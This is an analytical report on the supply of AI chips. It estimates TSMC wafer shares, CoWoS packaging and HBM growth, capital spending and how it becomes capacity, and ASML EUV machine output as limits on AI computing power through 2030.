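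Weak sales of phones and PCs wouldn't free much memory either. SemiAnalysis calculates that a 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM equal to about 3% of demand. If memory makers used those wafers for HBM instead, they would get only a third as many bits, enough to meet about 11% of HBM demand in 2026.

### AI's growing share of 3 nm wafers

Much of the room to shift 3 nm capacity to AI is already gone. SemiAnalysis estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output that year and 86% in 2027. The estimate includes host processors and networking chips as well as accelerators, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%.

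AI's share was low in 2025 partly because Nvidia, the largest buyer, still used 4 nm for its Blackwell chips. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers that year than all four AI designers combined. In 2026 Nvidia began moving to 3 nm with its next-generation Rubin chips and the accompanying Vera processor. Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's latest TPUs also use 3 nm.

AI's share of all advanced wafers must be rising quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Even if TSMC made no more 3 nm wafers in 2026 than the 1.28 million that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, AI's 60% share would be about 770,000 wafers. That is a fifth of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm output in 2025, before counting any Blackwell chips. If AI already uses at least a fifth of advanced wafers, shifting the rest to AI could increase its supply at most fivefold.

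The products losing wafers to AI chips are mainly phone processors from Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, and processors for PCs and servers. SemiAnalysis expected phones to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of those to AI would allow about 0.7 million more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7, if the memory and packaging were available. Phone makers may give up some wafers without a bidding war, because expensive memory is raising phone prices and reducing demand. In March they were still ordering for a small rise in phone sales, while SemiAnalysis saw signs of a fall of more than 10%.

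Displacement accounts for only part of the shift in AI's share to 86%. Phone makers had already planned to move some of their products to 2 nm, although the shortage of 3 nm wafers is speeding up the move. Others may sell older designs for longer. TSMC is also adding 3 nm capacity, with one new fab due to start production in the first half of 2027 and another a year later, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). If these plans add more capacity than SemiAnalysis assumed, AI's share could be lower than 86% even with the same number of AI chips.

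With AI's share of 3 nm wafers at 86%, reallocation could increase its supply by at most another 16%. There will be some room for reallocation again at 2 nm, where phone chips are again among the early products. AI designs are following, starting with part of AMD's MI400, so forecasters need to update which nodes they count as "advanced" every few years.

TSMC's revenue guidance also implies that AI accelerators' share of its revenue would about triple between 2024 and 2029. In January 2026 the company forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid- to high-50s percentage a year over that period, and its total revenue by nearly 25% a year (Patterson, 2026, *TSMC Will Struggle to Meet AI Demand for Years, Analysts Say*). At 57% a year, AI revenue would reach 9.5 times its 2024 level, while total revenue would reach about three times its 2024 level.

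That guidance now looks too low. TSMC's total revenue will have almost doubled between 2024 and 2026, so a 25% average would require growth of only about 16% a year over the remaining three years. According to EconoTimes, C.C. Wei said in October that the AI growth rate "probably will be higher" and noted that the rate excludes server processors.

### Why packaging capacity grew so fast

TSMC has expanded CoWoS packaging far faster than wafer production. It doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI collected analysts' estimates in wafers per month. A CoWoS wafer holds the interposers, the wired bases that connect logic dies to HBM. The growth rates below use the midpoint of each estimated range.

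| End of year | Wafers per month | Midpoint | Added during the year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 23,000 | 159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 32,500 | 87% |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 43% |

TSMC was expected to add almost as much capacity in 2026 as in 2025, but its growth rate was expected to halve because the base was larger. To match 2025's growth of 87%, the company would have had to add about 61,000 wafers a month. Growth slows even if the ends of the ranges are used instead of the midpoints, from at least 119% in 2024 to at most 69% in 2026.

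At its 2026 technology symposium, TSMC said that CoWoS capacity would grow by 90% a year from 2022 to 2027, the Taipei Times reported. The analysts' midpoints also imply average growth of 90% a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026. Extending that average into the future would be a mistake, because growth in 2026 was less than half as fast.

A year's output depends on average capacity, not year-end capacity. If capacity rises steadily between the midpoints, the average grew by 107% in 2025 and grows by 58% in 2026. TSMC's revenue gives some support to the 2026 figure. Advanced packaging was slightly more than 10% of revenue in 2025, and TSMC expected a low-teens percentage in 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). With total revenue up 44%, packaging revenue would grow by roughly 65–80%, though that growth would also reflect price changes and other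 kinds of packaging.

Packaging capacity could grow this quickly partly because it started from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that about 600,000 CoWoS wafers and 3.2–3.5 million advanced logic wafers were available for 2025's chips. Adding 350,000 wafers a year would have increased packaging capacity by almost 60% but logic capacity by only about 10%. A new process node can also grow quickly for this reason. TSMC plans to expand 2 nm capacity by 70% a year to 2028.

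Packaging is also easier to expand. The wires on an interposer are much wider than those inside a processor, so making them takes fewer steps and no EUV machines. In July 2026 TSMC planned to spend only 10–20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and similar work, and 70–80% on advanced processes, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Other companies can also do some of the packaging. TSMC has outsourced CoWoS work to the packaging firms ASE and Amkor, and Google and Amazon are adopting EMIB, a competing Intel process, for some of their chips.

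SemiAnalysis argues that TSMC sizes its CoWoS capacity to match the supply of 3 nm wafers, because packaging lines without dies would sit idle. The slower growth in 2026 therefore doesn't mean that packaging has reached a physical limit. In March, SemiAnalysis described packaging as tight but easing. TSMC's management still called packaging capacity short in July, so any easing had been limited.

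Growth in CoWoS wafers also overstates growth in the number of packages, because packages are getting bigger. TSMC's largest current interposers are 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and hold 12 stacks of HBM. The company aims to raise this to 14 times and 24 stacks by 2029. A wafer would then hold at least 60% fewer of the largest packages, although each would contain more silicon.

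### Splitting the growth in AI computing power

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the capacity added each year has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Growth was about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and the market was much smaller. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026.

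The 2.5× trend and Epoch AI's estimates of wafers and shares give a rough split of the growth for 2025. The growth in computing power per wafer is whatever the other two factors leave unexplained.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Part of total growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers, worldwide | 2.50 million | 3.83 million | 1.53× | 47% |
| Share used for AI | 7.1% | 10% | 1.41× | 37% |
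| Computing power per wafer | | | 1.16× | 16% |
| AI computing power | | | 2.5× | 100% |

If AI's share had not risen, AI computing power would have grown about 1.8×. Some of the growth in wafers came from TSMC refilling idle lines and converting others to newer processes, rather than from new factory capacity.

The split between growth in total wafers and growth in AI's share of them is uncertain, because the wafer total assumes constant wafer prices. If prices rose by 5%, total wafers grew by 46% and AI's share by 48%. AI's own wafer use does not depend on this assumption, because Epoch AI calculates it from chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from about 177,000 wafers to 383,000.

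The estimate of 16% growth in computing power per wafer is probably too low, because it counts wafers used for chips that Nvidia made but didn't sell in 2025. These chips include 600,000–700,000 H20s, a version for China that US export restrictions blocked in April 2025, and about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year. If a wafer yields about 45 of these large dies, the unsold chips used about 30,000 wafers. Excluding those wafers raises the growth to about 25%. If AI computing power also grew 2.7× in 2025, rather than the trend of 2.5×, the growth per wafer would be about 35%.

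The advertised gain from one chip to the next can be much larger than 35%, partly because the newer chip may contain more silicon. Nvidia's specifications give the B200, a Blackwell chip, about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit computing power of an H100. But the B200 has two large dies and the H100 has one, so each die supplies only about 15% more. The two chips use versions of the same process family, and the move to 3 nm should allow a larger gain per wafer.

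Per-chip figures can mislead in the same way. Estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) imply that the average TPU shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had about 21% more computing power than the average one shipped in the second, but some of that increase may come from using more silicon in each chip.

The choice of performance measure also affects the split. An H100-equivalent counts only a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes as an imperfect proxy for real performance. It excludes memory, and Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM compared with the H100's 80 GB. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× over a recent year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. For running agents, better chips contributed much more to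 growth than the 16% in the table.

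## From capital spending to new capacity

AI chip designers already use most of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, and a fast-growing share of its 3 nm wafers, so the supply of AI chips will depend increasingly on how many factories chipmakers build. Capital spending is an early public sign of that construction, because companies spend the money years before the new factories produce wafers.

### TSMC's spending since 2019

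TSMC's capital spending roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021, fell in 2023 and 2024, and will double again by the end of 2026 if the company spends as planned.

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Change | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 15 | | 44% |
| 2020 | about 18 | 17% | 40% |
| 2021 | 30.0 | 67% | 53% |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 21% | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.5 | −16% | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | −2% | 33% |
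| 2025 | 40.9 | 37% | 33% |
| 2026 (guidance) | 60–64 | 47–56% | about 35% |
| 2027 (analysts) | 75–90 | 21–45% | |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from TSMC (2024), and for 2024 and 2025 from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The first two rows come from Finboard's *TAIWAN SEMICONDUCTOR MANUFACTURING CO LTD (TSM) Cash flow* and are less precise, since Finboard's currency conversions for later years differ from TSMC's own by up to 3%. For 2027, 华尔街见闻 reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. The 2027 growth rates are measured from $62 billion, the midpoint of the 2026 guidance.

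From 2019 to 2025, TSMC's capital spending grew by about 18% a year, its revenue by 23% and its wafer shipments by 7%. The company therefore invested far more money in 2025 than in 2019, but a smaller share of its revenue.

A company's capital spending plans are only a rough guide to what it will spend. TSMC planned to spend $25–28 billion in 2021 and spent $30 billion (Patel, 2022, *TSMC Throws Down a $40B-$44B Gauntlet, Far Surpassing Intel And Samsung*). It then planned $40–44 billion for 2022 but spent $36.3 billion. It budgeted $32–36 billion for 2023 (TSMC, 2023) and again spent less than the low end of its range.

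The 2026 plan may also prove too high. TSMC left its budget unchanged in October (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), but it had spent only $40.6 billion in the first three quarters. Reaching even $60 billion would take $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, and the highest quarter so far was $15.7 billion. TSMC sometimes spends heavily at the end of a year. The fourth quarter made up 31% of its capital spending in 2022, and the same share in 2026 would bring the total to about $59 billion.

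### Equipment sales across the industry

Sales of chipmaking equipment show where the rest of the industry is investing. The forecast below is from SEMI (2026), in billions of dollars. The 2027 figures and most of the 2025 figures are calculated from SEMI's growth rates.

| Equipment for | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Growth per year, 2025–2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and logic | 65.6 | 78.0 | 92.1 | 104.7 | 17% |
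| DRAM | 27.9 | 38.8 | 49.4 | 56.9 | 27% |
| NAND | 10.6 | 13.9 | 18.2 | 20.8 | 25% |
| Testing | 11.7 | 15.3 | | 20.8 | 21% |
| Assembly and packaging | 6.1 | 6.7 | | 8.6 | 12% |
| All equipment, including other types | 134.7 | 165.9 | | 229.5 | 19% |

In July, SEMI forecast that equipment sales would grow 23% in 2026. That now looks low, since toolmakers' billings in the third quarter were 45% higher than a year earlier. But even 45% is only about a third of the 127% growth that WSTS forecasts for chip sales in 2026.

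The gap is widest in memory. SEMI forecasts that memory makers' equipment purchases will rise 37%, from $38.5 billion to $52.7 billion, while WSTS forecasts that memory sales will rise from $230 billion to $1,023 billion. Equipment purchases would therefore fall from 17% of memory sales to 5%. At 17% of sales, they would reach $171 billion in 2026, more than SEMI expects toolmakers to sell to the entire chip industry. High memory prices raised these companies' revenue much faster than anyone could have turned it into factories.

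### How spending turns into wafers

A chipmaker first buys land and constructs a building with a cleanroom, the dust-free hall where wafers are processed. It orders machines, installs them and connects them to power, gas and ultrapure water. Engineers then qualify the line by running test wafers until the process and the customers' chips meet their specifications. Production starts slowly and speeds up over several quarters. Yield, the share of chips that work, improves during this period, so the supply of working chips can grow faster than the number of wafers.

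TSMC's second fab in Arizona illustrates the delay. The company had finished the building by January 2026 and was installing machines that October, and it expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. On that schedule, the money spent on the building will yield no wafers for sale until at least a year and a half after construction ended.

Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes C.C. Wei telling analysts in January that the 2026 capital budget's contribution to output would be "almost none" that year and "a little bit" in 2027. TSMC was spending the money to increase supply in 2028 and 2029.

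Economists describe this process with a capital stock equation. A simple version for chip factories is

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − *r*) + earlier capex coming into use ÷ *c*,

where *r* is the share of capacity that the company retires each year and *c* is the cost of one unit of new capacity.

Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity, retires 5% a year and has been spending $12 billion a year on new units. Each unit costs $1 billion and comes into use two years after the company pays for it. In year 1 the company doubles its spending and keeps it at the new level. The last two columns show what happens if units bought from year 1 onwards cost 30% more.

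| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Capacity | Growth | Capacity with costlier units | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 24 | 107 | 7% | 107 | 7% |
| 2 | 24 | 114 | 6% | 114 | 6% |
| 3 | 24 | 132 | 16% | 126 | 11% |
| 4 | 24 | 149 | 13% | 139 | 10% |
| 5 | 24 | 166 | 11% | 150 | 8% |

Capex grows by 100% in year 1, while capacity grows by 7% that year and never by more than 16%. Capacity growth slows after year 3 because the company adds the same amount each year to a larger base. To keep capacity growing at 16% a year, the company would have to raise its capex by 16% every year, and by more if costs were rising.

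TSMC's accounts show a similar gap. According to TSMC's *Financial Highlights & Analysis*, the book value of its property, plant and equipment doubled from NT$1,352 billion at the end of 2019 to NT$2,694 billion at the end of 2022. Annual wafer shipments rose by about half over the same period. Adding later capital spending and subtracting depreciation gives a book value of roughly NT$3,900 billion at the end of 2025, 46% more than three years earlier. However, TSMC shipped slightly fewer wafers in 2025 than in 2022.

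But book value is a poor measure of physical capacity, because it includes fabs still under construction and leaves out machines that TSMC has fully written off but still uses. The comparison also treats all wafers alike, although TSMC spent most of this money on advanced processes.

### Why spending grows faster than capacity

Each new process needs more expensive factories than the last. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January that the capital spending needed for a given monthly output of 2 nm wafers was "substantially higher" than for 3 nm. It will be higher still for A14, which is due in 2028. TSMC doesn't publish the amounts.

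The growth in TSMC's advanced wafer output gives a rough estimate of what new capacity costs. Applying Epoch AI's assumed price to TSMC's 5 nm revenue gives about 1.0 million wafers in 2022, compared with 3.45 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025, an increase of about 205,000 wafers a month. Assuming a two-year delay between spending and output, the relevant capex is the $97 billion TSMC spent in 2021–2023. TSMC usually assigns 70–80% of its capex to advanced processes, which implies about $350 million for each additional 1,000 wafers of monthly output. The true figure could easily be quite different, because some of the money went to other advanced processes and some of the 3 nm wafers came from converted 5 nm lines.

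At that cost, the advanced-process part of the 2026 budget would pay for capacity to make about 1.6 million more wafers a year. Assuming 2 nm capacity costs 50% more, the same budget would pay for about 1.0 million. These additions equal 30–46% of TSMC's advanced output in 2025, but most would arrive in 2028 or later, when they will be a smaller percentage of a larger base.

Rising equipment prices also inflate capex. TSMC raised the midpoint of its 2026 budget from $54 billion in January to $62 billion in July. Asked why, Wei gave growing demand as the main reason and inflation as the second, saying "Now we buy the tools with inflation price" (LSEG transcript). He didn't say how much of the extra $8 billion came from higher prices.

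Much of the budget doesn't add capacity for advanced wafers. In 2026, about 10% goes to specialty processes, on top of the 10–20% for packaging, testing and mask making. Packaging used to take less than 10%, and Wei said in July that TSMC also had to buy more testers, which were in short supply. According to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, TSMC's board allocated $7.3 billion of a $15.0 billion appropriation to advanced processes. About a fifth of the total was for infrastructure, and another $3.6 billion was for research and for keeping existing factories running.

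Where fabs are built also matters. TSMC has announced $265 billion of investment in Arizona and says expansion abroad is one reason its capex is rising. It expects its overseas fabs to reduce gross margin by 3–4 percentage points in the next few years.

Output can also grow faster than capex would suggest, as it did in 2025. TSMC's 3 nm lines were running at about 70% of capacity early that year and around 100% by the end, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Filling them would have raised output by 43% without any new machines. The wafer counts from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis grew by 64% and 79% between the first and fourth quarters, so new or converted capacity added only about 15–25%. TSMC has since been pushing machines beyond their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance, but that can't raise output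 by another 43%.

### TSMC's capacity plans

At its May symposium, TSMC announced a target of growing 2 nm capacity by 70% a year, which would almost triple it in two years. An analyst on the July call said the company had also shown a chart with combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity growing 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei replied that the plans were now bigger. By October, TSMC expected 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027 alone.

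The growth rate of 2 nm capacity is a poor guide to the growth of advanced capacity as a whole, because 2 nm has such a small base. If 2 nm makes up 15% of TSMC's advanced capacity and grows 70%, while the rest grows 10%, the total grows 19%. If the rest grows 25%, the total grows 32%. Some of the new 2 nm output will also replace 3 nm wafers that phone makers would otherwise have bought.

SEMI's industry-wide forecasts are much lower. It expects spending on foundry and logic equipment to grow 17% a year to 2028, and higher costs will absorb some of that increase. In 2025, it forecast that the total area of silicon wafers, which covers every kind of chip, would grow about 6.5% a year. TSMC's plans for 2 nm are compatible with both figures because 2 nm is still a small part of the industry.

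SEMI may be underestimating investment in advanced logic, though. TSMC plans to increase capex by about $21 billion in 2026, while SEMI forecasts that equipment sales to all foundry and logic makers will rise by only $12 billion. TSMC's figure includes buildings and packaging, and SEMI expects growth in China to slow, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached its target, as Wei explained in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It is now adding 3 nm fabs several years after that process entered production. There are two in Taiwan, one in Arizona and one in Japan that is due to start production in 2028. In October the company said nearly 20 factories were under construction worldwide. It plans 13 new ones in Taiwan over the next few years, including packaging plants, and five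 or six abroad.

The largest announcements are the least definite. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, enough for at least four factories, but Wei wouldn't give a timetable and said the timing depended on the market. The investment research firm Morningstar suspects TSMC wants to be able to slow down if AI construction slows. Fabs that are already installing machines therefore deserve much more weight in a forecast than multi-year investment totals.

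### Whether TSMC invested too little

Ben Thompson of Stratechery argues that the chip shortage of 2026 stems from decisions TSMC made soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Cloud companies were rapidly increasing their capital spending, but TSMC's fell in 2023 and 2024 and, according to SemiAnalysis, did not pass its 2022 peak until 2025. Because new fabs take years to build, Thompson says, TSMC slowed the whole AI industry.

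Thompson doesn't think TSMC was irrational. A foundry's costs are mostly factories and machines, which it has to pay for whether or not customers order wafers. TSMC takes the loss if it builds too much, but if it builds too little, most of the cost falls on cloud companies that could have sold more computing. He concludes that only serious competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC take more risk.

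The argument for caution is based on earlier gluts. According to CNAS, customers ordered the same chips from several suppliers during the COVID-19 chip shortages to make sure they got enough, and manufacturers expanded to meet demand, some of which didn't exist. Memory makers have been through many such cycles, and CNAS counts more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s but only three main ones today. They too invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, at a time when they were losing money.

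TSMC's 2023 results show what idle factories cost. Shipments fell while depreciation and amortisation rose 22%, so depreciation and amortisation per wafer rose 55%. Gross margin still fell only from 59.6% to 54.4%, and the launch of 3 nm production caused part of that drop. TSMC could clearly afford a one-year slump. A longer one after the much larger investments of 2026 could hurt more, and Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real.

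TSMC can't decide how much capacity to build from customers' forecasts alone, because the forecasts can't all come true. If two rival designers each plan to win 60% of a market, their orders add up to 120% of it. Wei said in July that he believed every customer was telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC now checks for itself how data centre construction is progressing, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

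If TSMC had kept capex at its 2022 level in 2023 and 2024, it would have spent about $12 billion more. At the rough cost estimated above, the advanced-process share of that would have paid for capacity for about 0.3 million more wafers a year. That is 9% of TSMC's advanced output in 2025, but about 80% of the number of wafers that Epoch AI estimates AI chips used that year. Critics are therefore right that a modest increase in spending could have mattered a great deal to AI companies, provided that TSMC gave them the wafers.

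The extra wafers wouldn't have helped much in 2025, when packaging and HBM were the bottlenecks, but they would have been far more useful in 2026, after AI designers moved to 3 nm. TSMC's caution was defensible in 2023, when at least a fifth of its equipment was idle and it had little reason to expect this. But it was slow to change course. In January 2026 it still forecast revenue growth of close to 30% for the year, and by October it expected 44%.

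### Willingness and ability to invest

A company's capex can be low because it doesn't want to build more or because it can't. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC mostly didn't want to. It had enough money to build more, and still does. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent 54% of its operating cash flow on capex, and it ended September with about $126 billion in cash and securities, twice its capex budget for the year.

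By 2026 the ability to expand mattered more. In April Wei said TSMC was trying to bring forward as many equipment deliveries as it could. In July Huang expected no bottlenecks in TSMC's expansion plans, but in October he said equipment supply was tight. The shortfall in spending up to September is consistent with TSMC waiting for machines, though the timing of payments could also explain it.

TSMC's capex growth up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how fast the industry could expand if it tried. For most of that period, TSMC's spending reflected how much risk it chose to take. In 2021 it raised capex by about two-thirds, which shows how quickly it can increase spending once it decides to, though capacity may not grow as quickly.

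### Money from buyers

Buyers can make a chipmaker more willing to build by taking on some of the risk. Suppose a new fab will earn $15 billion over its life if demand holds up and lose $10 billion if it doesn't. Building it is worthwhile on average if the chance that demand holds up is above 40%. If customers guarantee half of any loss, the threshold falls to 25%.

AI companies could afford such guarantees. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, calls the situation a "fab CapEx overhang" and estimates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings would cover TSMC's capex for the previous three years. TSMC had been investing about $30 billion a year, and Nvidia used around a fifth of TSMC's capacity, so about $6 billion a year of factory investment supported roughly $200 billion of Nvidia's revenue. The five largest cloud companies planned to spend almost $700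 billion in 2026, according to CNAS, and TSMC's whole budget is about 9% of that.

TSMC has taken prepayments from buyers before. According to SemiAnalysis's 2022 article, it collected $6.7 billion in the second half of 2021 from customers who wanted more capacity than it had planned. Nvidia committed more than $3 billion, part of it to packaging and testing firms. TSMC's capex rose by $6.3 billion in 2022, slightly less than the prepayments it had collected. The prepayments didn't prevent the 2023 slump or stop TSMC from spending less than it had planned.

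Prepayments reduce a supplier's risk only if they are large compared with the cost of the fab and the customer can't get them back. A $1 billion deposit on a $20 billion fab leaves the owner with almost all of the risk. The long-term agreements that SK Hynix and Micron have signed in the current boom are a stronger commitment.

A buyer can also pay for the factory. In October Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project. The two sides had not agreed on how to cooperate, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate the plant. This arrangement would move much of the financial risk to the buyer, but the plant would still need the same machines and engineers as one that TSMC paid for.

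## Machines, buildings and skilled staff as limits on speed

A buyer who can pay for a chip factory still has to wait for the lithography machines, the building and the people to run it. A new factory takes two to three years to build. On current plans, the world's stock of EUV lithography machines will grow by about 20–26% a year to 2030.

### ASML's output of EUV machines

ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Nearly all were the standard low-NA type, and the rest were the newer high-NA type, which prints finer details. In July 2026, ASML (2026) estimated that it could make around 65 low-NA machines that year. It planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028.

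| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | High-NA | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | sales |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | sales |
| 2026 | about 65 | | capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | | planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | | capacity under study |

If ASML carries this out and sells everything it can make, its output of low-NA machines will grow by about 36% a year from 2025 to 2028.

By October customers wanted even more machines. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML was looking for ways to supply more than planned, mainly from 2028 onwards, and some customers already wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030. Some of this demand may not be real, since chip buyers have over-ordered in past shortages and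 chipmakers could do the same with machines.

ASML has fallen well short of an expansion plan before. In 2022 it wanted enough capacity to make 90 EUV machines and 600 of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*. In 2025 it sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines. TSMC and the memory makers had cut their spending in 2023 and 2024, which gave ASML less reason to expand. ASML's spending on property and equipment fell from €2.1 billion in 2024 to €1.6 billion in 2025, when it returned €8.5 billion to shareholders. The 9% growth in EUV sales in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how fast ASML could have grown if it had tried to expand faster.

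### Why optics and other suppliers set the pace

ASML depends on suppliers as specialised as it is. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel described the four main parts of an EUV machine. The light source, made by ASML's San Diego subsidiary Cymer, fires a laser at falling droplets of tin until they give off EUV light. The optics, mostly from the German company Zeiss, focus the light. Two fast-moving stages hold the wafer and the mask and must stay aligned to within about a nanometre.

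Lenses would absorb EUV light, so EUV machines use mirrors with many extremely thin coatings. Patel estimates that each machine has about 18 mirrors. At that rate, the low-NA machines ASML sold in 2025 needed about 800 mirrors, and those it might make in 2028 would need about 2,000. A small flaw in the coating or the curvature can make a mirror useless. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make these mirrors, and Zeiss can't quickly train more.

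ASML stated in its 2025 annual report that the capacity of Zeiss's chip division limits how many lithography machines ASML can make (James, 2026, *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*). *Lithography systems*, from heise online, also names Trumpf, which makes lasers for the light source, as a supplier ASML depends on heavily.

Zeiss broke ground on an expansion of its main site in Oberkochen in May 2022 and moved into a new building there in July 2026. The whole project adds about 25,000 square metres for production and related work, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). The new building holds offices, so the four years are only a rough guide to how long new production space takes. ASML began building its second Eindhoven campus in September 2026, and the campus would open in 2030 if it took as long.

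Frank Rohmund, the head of Zeiss's chip division, was confident in August that the company could meet the high demand, according to Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026). ASML's warning came two months later. Rohmund may have meant the quantities in ASML's July plan, which customer demand has since exceeded.

Patel thinks doubts about demand have slowed suppliers as much as technical difficulty has. Nvidia builds slightly less computing power than the AI companies ask for, and some firms further down the supply chain prepare for only half. Each then needs years to catch up after it changes its mind. In March, Patel forecast about 70 EUV machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. Four months later, ASML was considering about 110 low-NA machines for 2028. Suppliers can evidently move faster than Patel expected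 when they believe in the orders, though ASML has yet to deliver those machines.

Upgrades are a quicker way to add capacity. ASML can fit improved parts to machines customers already own, so each exposes more wafers an hour. Its sales of services and upgrades grew 26% in 2025, more than twice as fast as sales of new systems, and in July it said it was expanding its range of upgrades significantly.

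### From EUV machines to gigawatts of AI chips

Patel also estimates how many AI chips the world's EUV machines could support. The estimate is based on Nvidia's Rubin generation and measures chips by the data centre power they need, so one gigawatt (GW) means enough chips to fill a one-gigawatt data centre.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for 1 GW of chips | 55,000 at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM | |
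| EUV exposures for the 3 nm wafers | 20 per wafer | 1.1 million |
| EUV exposures for all the wafers | rough allowance for 5 nm and DRAM | about 2 million |
| Exposures per machine per year | 75 wafers an hour, 90% of the time | about 590,000 |
| Machines needed to make 1 GW a year | | about 3.5 |
| Machines in use by 2030 | 250–300 today, plus 70 in 2026, rising to 100 a year | about 700 |
| AI chips per year | every machine works only on AI chips | about 200 GW |

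The allowance for memory implies that each DRAM wafer needs almost five EUV exposures. A gigawatt of chips needs about three times as many DRAM wafers as 3 nm wafers, so memory takes up nearly as much EUV time as the processors do.

Going from 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range, to 700 in five years means growing about 20% a year. ASML's newer plans raise that rate only a little. If ASML makes 65, 85 and 110 machines in 2026, 2027 and 2028 and then stays at 110 a year, the total reaches about 755 by the end of 2030, enough for about 215 GW. If it instead keeps raising output by 30% a year until 2030, the total grows 26% a year and reaches about 860 machines, enough for about 245 GW. Because chipmakers keep using their old machines, even fast growth in sales of new ones has little effect on the total at first.

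ASML's machines cost little compared with the AI data centres that use the chips they make. Patel estimates that 3.5 machines cost $1.2 billion and a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the extra $1.2 billion would be about 2% of the cost of that data centre, and the machines would keep making chips for years afterwards. AI companies could easily pay more, but that wouldn't get 2,000 mirrors made at short notice.

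### Why 200 gigawatts is an upper bound

The 200 GW figure assumes that no phone, PC or ordinary server gets a chip made with EUV. Epoch AI estimates that AI accelerators used only about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt of new capacity every week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the 200 GW.

The same arithmetic gives 71–86 GW a year for the machines that existed in early 2026. Patel expected data centres in the United States, the largest market, to add about 20 GW that year. The world was therefore probably using well under half of its EUV capacity for AI, and the other inputs would have run out long before the machines did. The estimate also assumes that all 700 machines will work throughout 2030, although those that arrive during the year will run for only part of it. ASML has to take each machine apart for shipping,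 then rebuild and test it at the customer's fab, which takes months.

But 200 GW is an upper bound only at today's machine speeds. Patel deliberately ignores improvements in the machines, though these have been large. At 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, the same 700 machines would support about 270 GW. A later process could lower the total by using EUV for more layers. With 25 exposures per logic wafer instead of 20, the total would be about 175 GW. Computing power per gigawatt also rises from one chip generation to the next, so computing power could keep growing even if gigawatts were capped.

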